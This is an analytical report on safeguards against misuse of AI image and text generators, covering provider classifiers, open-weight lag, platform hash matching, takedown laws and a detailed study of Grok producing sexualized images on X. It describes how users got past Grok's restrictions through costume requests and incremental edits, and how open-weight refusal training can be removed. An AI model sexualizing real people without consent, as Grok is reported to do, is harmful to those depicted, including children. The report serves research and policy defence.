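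O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, so blanket statements in either direction don't help. *Capability Control Should Be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), a position paper, goes further and separates alignment, which often depends on context and preferences, from hard limits that should hold even when someone deliberately tries to get around them. It recommends combining limits on the training data, on the model itself and on its inputs, outputs and actions, because each kind fails in its own way.

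Detailed instructions for producing a nerve agent are a good candidate for a hard limit. Hardly anyone needs them, so a provider can block them without knowing who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a bioterrorist can get by on general questions, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering to be sure of giving no help. But a check can be worthwhile without that certainty. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step. A classifier that removes much of the detail makes the project harder, even if it lets general biology through.

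Experience since then gives some support to both sides. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. The large cut in those blocks two months later suggests that general biology is easier to separate from dangerous biology than they thought, unless the narrower rules provide much less protection.

The phishing example also assumes that the model writes only the email. If an agent also builds the fake login page, its work contains the evidence of phishing that the email alone lacked, and both the agent and any classifier that reads the work have access to it. As people hand over larger parts of a task, the provider sees more of its purpose. Someone who knows this can still hide the purpose by splitting the task between two providers.

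A provider can also get context from outside the conversation. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that systems that infer a user's situation from the text are easy to fool, because the user can invent one. It proposes checking identity or institutional affiliation instead. These checks would help with the drug developer and the poisoner, but less with phishing, since a verified marketing manager can still write a dishonest email.

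For placement, the objection is strongest when the output is common and most people use it harmlessly, so a broad block would obstruct many legitimate uses. It is weakest when almost nobody has a legitimate use for the output and one recipient can do great damage with it.

### Models that run without the provider

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out all of these checks. Before releasing a model, a developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that with further training. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still run checks, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest holding all hosts to standards for monitoring misuse. Such standards wouldn't affect people who run the model on their own hardware.

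How much this undermines a provider's checks depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model on a general index of AI abilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

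The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and several earlier flagship models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release. Closed labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

A general index is a poor guide to a particular danger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) measured cybersecurity separately. The leading open-weight model on that measure, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag for biology could be different, especially if developers remove dangerous material from the training data.

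An open-weight model half a year behind the leading models can still do harm. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A refusal by Claude or ChatGPT would not have stopped anyone with that model from creating those attacks.

On these figures, a provider's checks therefore restrict a new ability for about three to seven months before a comparable model is available without them. Software companies can use that time to fix vulnerabilities with the stronger model's help. Afterwards, the checks still stop people who lack the skill or money to run a large model themselves, but they do less against a well-equipped group. The case for a strict check on an ability should weaken once an open-weight model offers the same help, and the provider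 should then look again at how many legitimate users it is blocking.

The newest abilities have no open-weight equivalent, so the provider's checks matter most for them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", though Amodei gave no figures for that standard.

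Separately from this pause, Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the training delay is meant to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted it.

Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on defences elsewhere. But many of those defences don't exist yet for a model more capable than any the public can use.

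The pause also reverses Anthropic's choice in June to release Fable 5 with a crude block on biology instead of waiting for a better one. Developers of open-weight models have no such reason to wait, so a long pause would shrink the lead that makes the classifiers worth having.

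## Screening at distribution, from upload to takedown

A provider's checks can't stop someone from making a picture with a downloaded model on their own computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models built to imitate particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 it analysed in detail, 96% imitated women. A platform can check pictures at upload, whichever model made them.

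A platform also sees a post's context and audience, which the provider can't. For intimate images, the most useful evidence comes from the person depicted, because the pixels don't show whether that person consented. A sexual picture that a couple made together and a fake one of a classmate may look equally real to a classifier.

### Hash matching at upload

The check that takes the least computation looks for a file's hash, or digital fingerprint, on a list of known hashes. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so platforms also check pictures using perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look alike.

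Suppose the hash is a string of 256 ones and zeros, and the platform treats two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in at most 31 digits. The hashes of two unrelated pictures will differ in about 128 digits, so accidental matches should be rare. Saving a picture at lower quality might change only a few digits, but cropping, mirroring or editing it with AI could change more than 31. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, warn that edited copies can get past such filters.

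A newly generated picture isn't on any hash list, so if someone generates 100 different fake nudes of a classmate and posts each one once, hash matching stops none of them. If they instead post one picture 100 times and the platform adds its hash after the tenth upload, matching can stop the other 90.

StopNCII, a service that social media platforms use, lets people create a hash of an intimate picture on their own device and share only the hash. Someone who fears that a former partner will post a real photograph can do this in advance. The target of a fake usually can't, because she has no copy until the picture is circulating. An AI provider that bans an account for making intimate fakes could help by passing the hashes of the account's earlier pictures to platforms.

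Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, announced stricter rules on 16 November 2026 in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The rules extend the legal duty to use hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove such imagery. This should catch known material when someone uploads it again, but detecting newly generated abuse images will still require a classifier or a report.

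### Classifiers before publication

How well a classifier can stop a new fake depends partly on the platform's rules. On a site that bans all nudity, the classifier only has to recognise nudity. X allows consensual adult content, so the same classifier would flag permitted pictures there along with the fakes. Sexual images of children are easier to screen in this respect, because no context makes them acceptable.

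A platform could hold flagged pictures until a person reviews them. Suppose a site that allows nudity receives 10 million pictures a day, and 1 in 10,000 is an intimate fake. A classifier that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will hold about 101,000 pictures a day, of which 900 are fakes. At 30 seconds per picture, the site needs about 105 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day, and they still can't tell who consented. The site could shorten the queue by holding only pictures with a second warning sign, such as a caption that names a school.

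In the fake photograph of a politician's arrest, a classifier may recognise the politician and the handcuffs, but it can't determine from the picture alone whether the arrest happened. A program trained to spot AI-made images could show that the picture is synthetic, though it may do worse on images from generators released after its training. It also can't determine whether the picture was made as propaganda or satire.

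### Watermarks and provenance data

If the generator marked the picture, the platform can look for the mark. A provenance record such as C2PA is attached to the file and has a digital signature that the platform can verify. A screenshot of the picture doesn't include the record. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot, but the platform needs a detector for that particular generator's pattern.

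The rates at which these conditions hold multiply. Suppose 60% of fake arrest photographs come from generators that add watermarks, 80% of those watermarks survive editing, and the platform has detectors for 75% of the surviving ones. The platform will then identify 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 36%, of the fakes. The 64% it misses will include most of the fakes made by people who took precautions, since they can choose a generator that adds no watermark.

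A watermark shows where a picture came from, but not whether it does harm. Most watermarked pictures are presumably harmless illustrations and jokes, so a platform that blocked them all would make many mistakes. Watermarks are more useful when combined with other evidence. If a caption presents a picture as a news photograph and the watermark shows that a model made it, the platform has good reason to act. But someone could also forge a watermark on a real photograph to discredit it.

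India's 2026 amendments to its IT rules require large platforms to ask users whether a post is synthetic and to check the answers by technical means. If a user lies about a post made with a model that doesn't mark its output, the platform has to rely on a classifier.

### Reducing reach during a review

A platform that isn't sure about a post can limit who sees it while someone reviews it. It might leave the post visible to followers but keep it out of recommendations, or switch off sharing.

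Suppose a review takes four hours, and a flagged post would normally get 10,000 views in that time. If the platform cuts the post's reach by 80%, it gets 2,000 views before the decision, 8,000 fewer than normal. If one in five flagged posts is harmful, the platform loses or delays 32,000 views of acceptable posts for every 8,000 views of harmful posts it prevents.

Holding the same five posts back completely would prevent 10,000 harmful views and suppress 40,000 acceptable ones. Reducing their reach would lower both numbers but keep the ratio at 1 to 4, because the ratio depends on the classifier's precision. Reduced reach is still often the better choice under uncertainty, since a speaker who reaches some people is much better off than one who reaches nobody. But it can still harm speakers whose posts are acceptable. For example, a journalist's photograph may have lost its news value by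 the time a reviewer clears it.

Reducing reach works well for the arrest picture, which does little damage without a large audience. It works poorly for the fake nude, because twenty views can be devastating if the viewers are the victim's classmates. It does nothing in a private group chat, where every member gets the message and no ranking system limits who sees it.

### Reports from users and trusted flaggers

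A report can identify a new fake that every automated check has missed, but only if someone sees the fake and objects to it. Members of a forum devoted to fake nudes are unlikely to object, and the woman depicted may not know the forum exists.

Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators can certify expert organisations as trusted flaggers, and platforms must give priority to the flaggers' notices. The process took more than eight months for HateAid, a German organisation that counsels people affected by online abuse, according to its *Rights without reach*. The German regulator also required someone who had passed at least the first state law exam to make or approve every report.

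HateAid tested the ordinary reporting system between April 2024 and July 2025. Lawyers selected 301 items that they judged highly likely to be illegal, such as incitement to hatred and insults, and reported them on five platforms. After a simple report, platforms removed 44% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Internal complaints and out-of-court dispute bodies raised the total to 57%.

| Platform | Removed after a report, 2024 | Removed after a report, 2025 | Reports decided within 24 hours |
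|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 65% | 41% | 80% |
| Instagram | 29% | 40% | 63% |
| TikTok | 26% | 46% | About 87% in 2024 (including complaints), 64% in 2025 |
| X | About 67% | About 67% | 99% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% | 92% in 2024, 80% in 2025, of those it answered |

When YouTube answered, it usually answered within a day, but it removed only about a third of the items and never announced a decision on many of the others. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and no court had ruled on most of these comments, so the percentages partly measure how often the platforms agreed with HateAid's lawyers. HateAid received its certification in June 2025, near the end of the tests, so the results also provide little evidence of how much priority helps.

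One result is relevant to any content a filter hasn't seen before, though the tests didn't focus on AI-generated content. People on TikTok disguised illegal comments with emojis and unusual characters. The meaning was clear to human readers, but in 2024 TikTok made no decision on 71% of reports about these comments for at least three months.

Reporting is also harder than it needs to be. On Facebook, HateAid needed five clicks to report a threat as a breach of the platform's terms and at least fifteen to report it as illegal. A white paper from Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab calls the reporting systems for intimate images opaque, inconsistent and burdensome for survivors. The news site Indicator looked at how platforms take such reports under the new US law and found an online form that didn't mention deepfakes.

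### Copyright and consent on X

Li and colleagues tested what happens after someone reports a newly generated image. They created nude pictures of five invented women, checked that the faces matched no real person, and posted 50 copies on X from ten new accounts. They waited at least ten days to give X a chance to find the pictures itself. X evidently found none of them, since the researchers then reported all 50.

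They reported 25 pictures through X's form for non-consensual nudity and another 25 as copyright violations under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice. X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the accounts. It removed none of the pictures in the nudity group within three weeks and took no action against those accounts.

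Audience size can't explain the difference, since both groups of pictures had small audiences, averaging eight views per picture. Low viewership might still have delayed review of both groups if X ranks reports by audience. A possible flaw is that the nudity form requires official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have, so X might respond better to a report from a real person. The results also date from 2024, before US law required platforms to remove such images.

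Copyright is a poor substitute for that duty. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so someone whose face appears in a fake may have no claim. X also passes the complainant's name and street address to whoever posted the picture, who may be a stalker. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Law of One's Own* that the DMCA is ineffective for intimate images.

In a preliminary test for the audit, reporting one copy of a picture didn't remove another, even when the same account had posted both. A platform that added the hash of every confirmed picture to its own list could have caught the second copy automatically.

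### X's first report to Ofcom

In May 2026, X also told Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal terrorist and hate content in the UK within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours, measured over three months. It agreed to send performance data every quarter for a year, according to Ofcom (2026).

The first quarterly report, which Ofcom discussed in October, showed that X had met the targets. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removes the content. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* adds that the same material seems to reappear on the platform and that Ofcom will check the figures with its own tests.

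The targets count reviews, so a platform could meet them while wrongly rejecting every report. They also allow long waits. If X reviewed 85% of reports after 10 hours and the rest after 100 hours, it would meet both targets with an average of 23.5 hours, although 15% of reports would have waited more than four days.

X did well in HateAid's tests but poorly in the nudity audit. Legal pressure is one plausible explanation, though the tests differed in many ways. HateAid reported content as illegal under the Digital Services Act, and the copyright notices relied on the DMCA, while the nudity reports relied only on X's own policy.

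### How long the law allows

Lawmakers have since set deadlines for removing intimate images. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that President Trump signed it in May 2025 but the removal duty took effect only in May 2026. India's amended rules, in force since February 2026, cut the deadline for intimate images from 24 hours to two, and the deadline for obeying a court or government order from 36 hours to three.

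| Rule | Content | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent, real or AI-made | 48 hours | A valid request from the person depicted or a representative |
| EU Digital Services Act | Any illegal content | No fixed time; hosts must act "expeditiously" | The host's knowledge of the content, often from a notice |
| India's IT rules, intimate images | Nudity, sexual acts and impersonation, including altered images | 2 hours | A complaint from the person depicted or a representative |
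| India's IT rules, official orders | Unlawful content in general | 3 hours | A court or government order |
| Ofcom's measures on intimate images | Illegal intimate images, including deepfakes | Measures due in autumn 2026 | Nothing; platforms must have them running in advance |

All five platforms in HateAid's tests have also signed the EU's voluntary code on hate speech, with its 24-hour benchmark.

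Most of these deadlines start only after someone has noticed the picture. Even if the victim complained as soon as it was posted, a platform that took the full two hours India allows would act after the median tweet had received half of its first day's views.

Ofcom's approach could avoid some of this delay. In 2025 it proposed that platforms use hash matching to counter the spread of such images, including deepfakes. Hash matching blocks a known picture before publication but can't recognise a new one. Ofcom (2026) warned companies on 9 September that its measures against the spread of these images would be due within weeks. The US law partly combines the two approaches, because a platform that removes a picture must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

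### Do short deadlines cause over-removal?

A platform with little time to investigate has to weigh two risks. Let p be the chance that a reported post is illegal, F the expected penalty for leaving an illegal post up, and c the cost to the platform of wrongly removing a legal one. Removing the post is cheaper when

p × F > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c/(c + F)

Suppose the law sets a fine of €250,000, a missed post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to one, and a wrongful removal costs the platform €10 in lost business. The expected fine for a missed post, F, is then €250, and the platform loses less on average by removing any post with more than a 3.8% chance of being illegal. With more time, it could pay a reviewer €2 to determine whether a post is illegal. For a post with a 50% chance of being illegal, this is cheaper than removing it unread, which costs €5 on average.

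In June 2020, France's Constitutional Council struck down the central provisions of the Avia law, which required platforms to remove manifestly illegal hate content within 24 hours of a user's report or face a fine of up to €250,000. The Council objected that platforms would have to judge difficult cases quickly, without a court, and would face a penalty from the first failure. It reasoned that this would encourage them to remove whatever people reported, whether or not it was legal.

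The Council also rejected a one-hour deadline for removing terrorist content and child sexual abuse material that the authorities had identified. It objected that officials alone decided what was illegal and that platforms had no time to get a judge's ruling before complying.

The copyright half of the X audit gives this argument some unexpected support. US law generally doesn't recognise copyright in a picture made by a machine without a human author, so the researchers' copyright claims were probably invalid. X still removed every picture and suspended the accounts. It had asked for more information when an early test notice was too short, which suggests it checked more carefully that notices were complete than that the claims in them were valid.

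The same formula predicts too little removal when penalties are weak. If F is only €1, the platform does better by leaving up any post with less than a 91% chance of being illegal. HateAid found that platforms left many apparently illegal comments online under the Digital Services Act, and noted that regulators had not yet imposed any sanctions. Honest disagreement about the law could also explain why those comments stayed up. Still, the size of the penalty probably matters as much as the length of the deadline.

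One reply to the French objection is to treat clear and unclear cases differently. The platform immediately removes obvious violations, such as an image whose hash matches a confirmed abuse image, and reduces the reach of unclear cases until someone reviews them. Reviewers could then spend three days on a hate speech report that depends on irony or context, while the post's reach stays reduced. The Council's concern about difficult cases is much weaker if the deadline doesn't apply to them.

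Someone must still decide what is obvious under this scheme, and fining them for misjudging it would bring back the old incentive. The scheme also fits intimate images poorly, because it is often unclear whether the person consented, yet waiting does great harm. The better rule is probably to hide the picture as soon as someone credibly claims to be the person in it, and to investigate afterwards. This exposes adult performers to malicious reports that cost them income. The Take It Down Act adds to that risk by protecting platforms from liability for good-faith removals, even of lawful pictures.

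### Whether a new law reduced activity

A takedown deadline works only on sites that try to meet it. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider cut it off. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined whether activity then fell on three other forums. One was 4chan, and they don't name the other two to avoid sending them visitors.

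For each category of fake images, the researchers built a comparison from other pornography categories on the same site, weighted so that the mixture closely followed the fake category before the vote. They needed this because a forum may be growing anyway, which could distort a simple before-and-after comparison. If the mixture predicts 1,000 posts in a later week and the fake category gets 1,200, the estimated effect is 200 posts. They also repeated the calculation for each ordinary category, as if the events had targeted that one, to see how often a gap as striking would arise by chance.

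Activity rose on all three forums. The deepfake section of one unnamed site gained 737 posts a week relative to the comparison, and 111 newly active contributors. On the other unnamed site, the AI-generated category gained 103 posts and 11 contributors, while two related categories showed no significant change. The 4chan board for adult requests gained 3,294 posts a week, about a third of its average volume during the study. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86.1% were requests for a fake sexual image of someone, often a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate.

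Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity to other sites without reducing it overall. The evidence that activity on these forums did not fall is good, but the evidence that the events caused the rise is weaker. On the first unnamed site, activity began to climb in mid-March, before the vote. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April, and the comparison for 4chan used so few boards that even the most extreme result would arise by chance one time in ten. If better image generators appeared that spring, they would have increased AI-made posts without affecting the other categories. Data from three forums also can't show what happened to total activity across the internet.

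The data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to obey the 48-hour rule. The data can therefore show how users reacted to the new criminal ban and the closure of a large site, but not whether compulsory takedown works.

### Intervening around the platform

When a forum won't remove anything, other companies may still be able to act. Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology behind AI-generated intimate images. Training datasets, generative models, and the apps or websites people use to run the models help create the images. Distribution channels spread them, and deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores help people find images or tools. Developer platforms and services such as web hosting keep the system running, and payment processors let people make money from it.

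| Point of intervention | Evidence that Ding and colleagues cite |
|---|---|
| App stores | 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's could undress people in photographs; users had downloaded them more than 705 million times |
| Search engines | 99.69% of Google searches for a public figure's name plus "deepfake" led to a sexual deepfake site on the first page |
| Advertising platforms | 34 "nudifier" services, which relied on social media advertising and referral links, had over 24 million visitors in September 2023 |
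| Developer platforms | After Civitai banned models of real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face |
| Hosting and sign-in services | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 nudifier websites, and 53 used Google's sign-in |
| Payment processors | 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to stop serving sellers of such tools and images |

The download figure probably overstates the abuse, since some of those apps may have ordinary uses. The more useful finding is that many of these services depend on only a few companies, so a regulator who persuades two app stores or two hosting companies may affect dozens of nudifiers at once. Google and Apple removed dozens of such apps after press coverage.

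Few US laws apply at these points. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly covered technology companies. Most of the laws punish individuals who make or share the images, and the federal removal duty covers only distribution channels. In May 2026 Minnesota went further and barred operators of websites and apps from letting users "nudify" a picture.

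These measures are much blunter than a classifier. A payment processor that drops a site also cuts off any lawful business it does, and a hosting company can't remove one picture from a forum without taking the whole forum offline. Such measures make most sense against services built for abuse, which have little lawful use. Even then, people may move elsewhere, as happened with the Civitai models, so the measures often just delay users and require some extra effort from them. That may be enough to stop a teenager who would have made a fake nude of a classmate on impulse, but a committed member of a deepfake forum will probably move to the next site with the others.

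## Grok on X, where generating an image also published it

A member of a deepfake forum has to make a picture with one service and then post it on another, but on X, Grok did both. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Users can mention Grok's account in a reply to any post, and it answers publicly in the thread. In December 2025, X began letting people use Grok to edit pictures already on the platform. Someone could reply to a woman's photograph asking Grok to remove her clothes, and the edited picture would appear underneath as a new public post.

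### The flood and the restrictions

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. It dates the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), dates the surge to two days earlier, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing.

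Most mentions of Grok appeared under someone else's post. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 mentions from 25 December to 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies came from someone other than the original post's author. At least a quarter of all mentions asked for an image.

On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it added technical restrictions meant to stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

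### Counting the images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualized images of people, which implies about 3 million in total, or 190 a minute. The definition covered sexual positions and situations, sexual fluids, and people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

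Researchers who checked apparent ages by hand also found 101 sexualized images in the sample that appeared to show children. That implies about 23,000 in total, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 allowing for sampling error. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. This goes further than the Center's count, which included swimwear and so may cover some legal images.

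The New York Times estimate is lower, at least 1.8 million in nine days, at least partly because it counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. The reporters ran two models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find pictures of women and another to classify those pictures as sexual or not, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualized pictures of women. In Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images, most of them from before the peak, 53% showed someone in minimal attire.

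None of these figures is a count of non-consensual images. The Center didn't collect the prompts or the original pictures, so it couldn't tell whether a woman shown in a bikini was a real person, was already wearing one in the original, or had agreed to the edit.

### What Grok still produced in February and March

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, looked at whole conversations instead. X had turned down their request for research access under the Digital Services Act, so they set up ten accounts that opened Grok's page of replies at random times and saved the latest conversations, usually about 20 at a time. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of these, and they could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

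Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that reads both text and pictures, checked whether the user in each conversation had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It judged compliance by comparing the original picture with the edited one. It flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria. To expose as few people as possible to the material, the researchers had one person review all the flagged conversations. That reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations.

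In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Leaving these out gives the lower figure of 2.94%. The wording of a request is only a rough guide to consent, since someone can falsely claim to be the person shown or ask on behalf of a friend who agreed.

To validate the screening, three of the researchers independently labelled 200 conversations, half of them flagged by the model, and treated the majority view as correct. They agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.725 for requests and 0.736 for compliance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person or counted as intimate. The model caught 98.5% of the requests and 98.3% of the cases of compliance, but it also raised many false alarms, so the manual review was necessary.

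Those detection rates probably overstate how well the model detects real cases. The sample is so small that the rates reflect only about one missed case per label. If the model missed one real case in every 100 conversations that it didn't flag, it missed about 470 in the full data, and the true share is nearer 4%. A single miss is too little evidence for a firm correction. The 1,436 conversations with missing pictures add uncertainty, because X may have removed some of those pictures for being intimate fakes. If all the missing pictures were intimate fakes, the share would be 5.8%.

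The same numbers roughly indicate how well such a model would work as a check before posting. It wrongly flagged 1,117 of about 48,500 acceptable conversations, a false-positive rate of 2.3%. That is 23 times the rate assumed for the imaginary chatbot check earlier, but precision was 58%, compared with 9% for the chatbot check, because the base rate was about 300 times higher. X would have wrongly withheld about three acceptable results for every four intimate fakes it stopped. Only one in 40 public Grok conversations contained a generated image, so X could use a fairly large model. Results would be worse once users learned to get around the check.

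A review of accounts would also have helped. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active users produced a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended every user immediately after their first case, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%, provided nobody came back under a new account. The other 55% were first cases, which only a check on the request or the image could have stopped.

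### Why 65% and 3% aren't a before and after

It is tempting to conclude that the January restrictions cut the problem from 65% of images to 3%. But the studies counted different things.

| Study | Period (2025–26) | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualized images of people, including swimwear | 65% |
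| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people, which Grok fulfilled | 2.94–3.05% |

If a user asks for a picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit, the result counts towards the 65% but not the 3%. The same is true if someone in a holiday photograph was already wearing a bikini and the user only asked for a different beach. In principle, both figures could come from the same 1,000 conversations if 650 ended in a picture of someone in revealing clothing but only 30 of those users had asked for an intimate picture of a real person.

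In January, the share of intimate fakes was probably well above 3%, because the requests Bouchaud collected often contained words such as "her", "remove" and "bikini". But nobody measured it then the way Fontana and colleagues did later. They have no data from before the restrictions and write that they can't tell whether the share rose, fell or stayed the same.

The users had also changed, since by February only paying users could generate images through Grok's account. And a share doesn't measure volume. Fontana and colleagues don't know what fraction of Grok's replies they collected, so we can't use their 1,526 cases to estimate a total to compare with the Center's 3 million.

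### Limiting generation and removing images

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images from Grok's account fell significantly after X restricted image generation to paying users, which is the best evidence that the limit helped. This compares the same measure before and after the change, though some of the drop may have come from fading interest, and some users may have moved to the app or the website. The limit was also crude, because it stopped people who didn't pay from making harmless images too.

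The technical restrictions left gaps. Fontana and colleagues found intimate fakes throughout the five weeks they studied, usually in a low single-digit percentage of each day's image conversations, with a peak slightly above 6%. In June, a Wired investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website. In September, *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned content.

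Removal worked badly even for sexualized images of children, where the case for it was strongest. On 15 January, 29% of these images in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. They were 7 to 17 days old by then, which is longer than most posts take to reach their audience. Even after a post was removed, the image could still be opened at its direct web address. The 29% comes from only about 29 images, and it doesn't show how quickly the others were removed.

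Human reviewers would have struggled to keep up. Grok produced about 290 images a minute during those 11 days. At 30 seconds per image, X would have needed 145 people reviewing at all times.

Action against users after they have generated an image can punish them and perhaps deter others, but it can't prevent that image from being made. Masnick and Bode, of the technology blog Techdirt, note that police have arrested several people for using Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X itself reported them.

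### Four steps become one

Fontana and colleagues contrast this case with earlier image abuse, in which making and spreading an intimate fake took four steps. The user had to find a capable tool, obtain and upload a picture of the target, generate the fake in private, and post it publicly. Each step took some effort, and because posting was separate from generating, a platform could check the uploaded fake before it was published.

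On X, the tool is part of the platform, the target's picture is usually there already, and the output is a public post, so a user can complete all four steps with one reply. Ranking, user reports and takedown can still limit the damage, but only after the picture is posted. It often appears directly below the target's own post, where people who know her are likely to see it.

X could restore the gap between generating an image and publishing it by holding each image until a check has finished. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking before publication whether an edit sexualizes a real person. This wouldn't fully replace the old arrangement, in which a platform could catch images that another company's generator had let through. The same corporate group decides what Grok may generate and what X may show, so a decision to tolerate risky content can weaken both checks.

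The merger has one advantage for safety, because X holds evidence that is normally split between two companies. A company that only runs an image generator can't tell whose photograph a user has uploaded, but X can often see that the person asking for an edit isn't the person who posted the picture. It could then refuse to make anyone's clothing more revealing. Users could get around this by first posting the photograph from their own account, but that would at least bring back one of the old steps.

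The recommended check has to cover the whole conversation because many of the requests look harmless alone. In 28.4% of confirmed cases, users asked for a specific costume, typically by supplying one picture of the target and another of the outfit. They might write only that the person should wear this. Other users made a series of small edits. If a user asks for a shorter dress, then thinner fabric, then a different pose, a check that compares each picture only with the previous one may find three minor changes. Comparing the last picture with the original would reveal the cumulative effect. Similar reasoning favours classifiers that read the prompt and the answer together.

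A filter on particular words or on nudity would miss much of this. Of the confirmed cases, 54.1% asked for a sexualized outfit of some kind, but only 5.2% specifically asked for swimwear, the example X used when announcing its restrictions. The restrictions may have blocked the best-known request and let similar ones through, but this is a guess without earlier data for comparison.

### The investigations

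Almost a year later, neither the European Union nor the UK has announced a decision on Grok. The EU case began on 26 January 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions or assesses Grok as a risk, and that X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". (X's €120 million fine from late 2025 belongs to a separate case, in which the EU accepted X's corrective measures in July, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports.)

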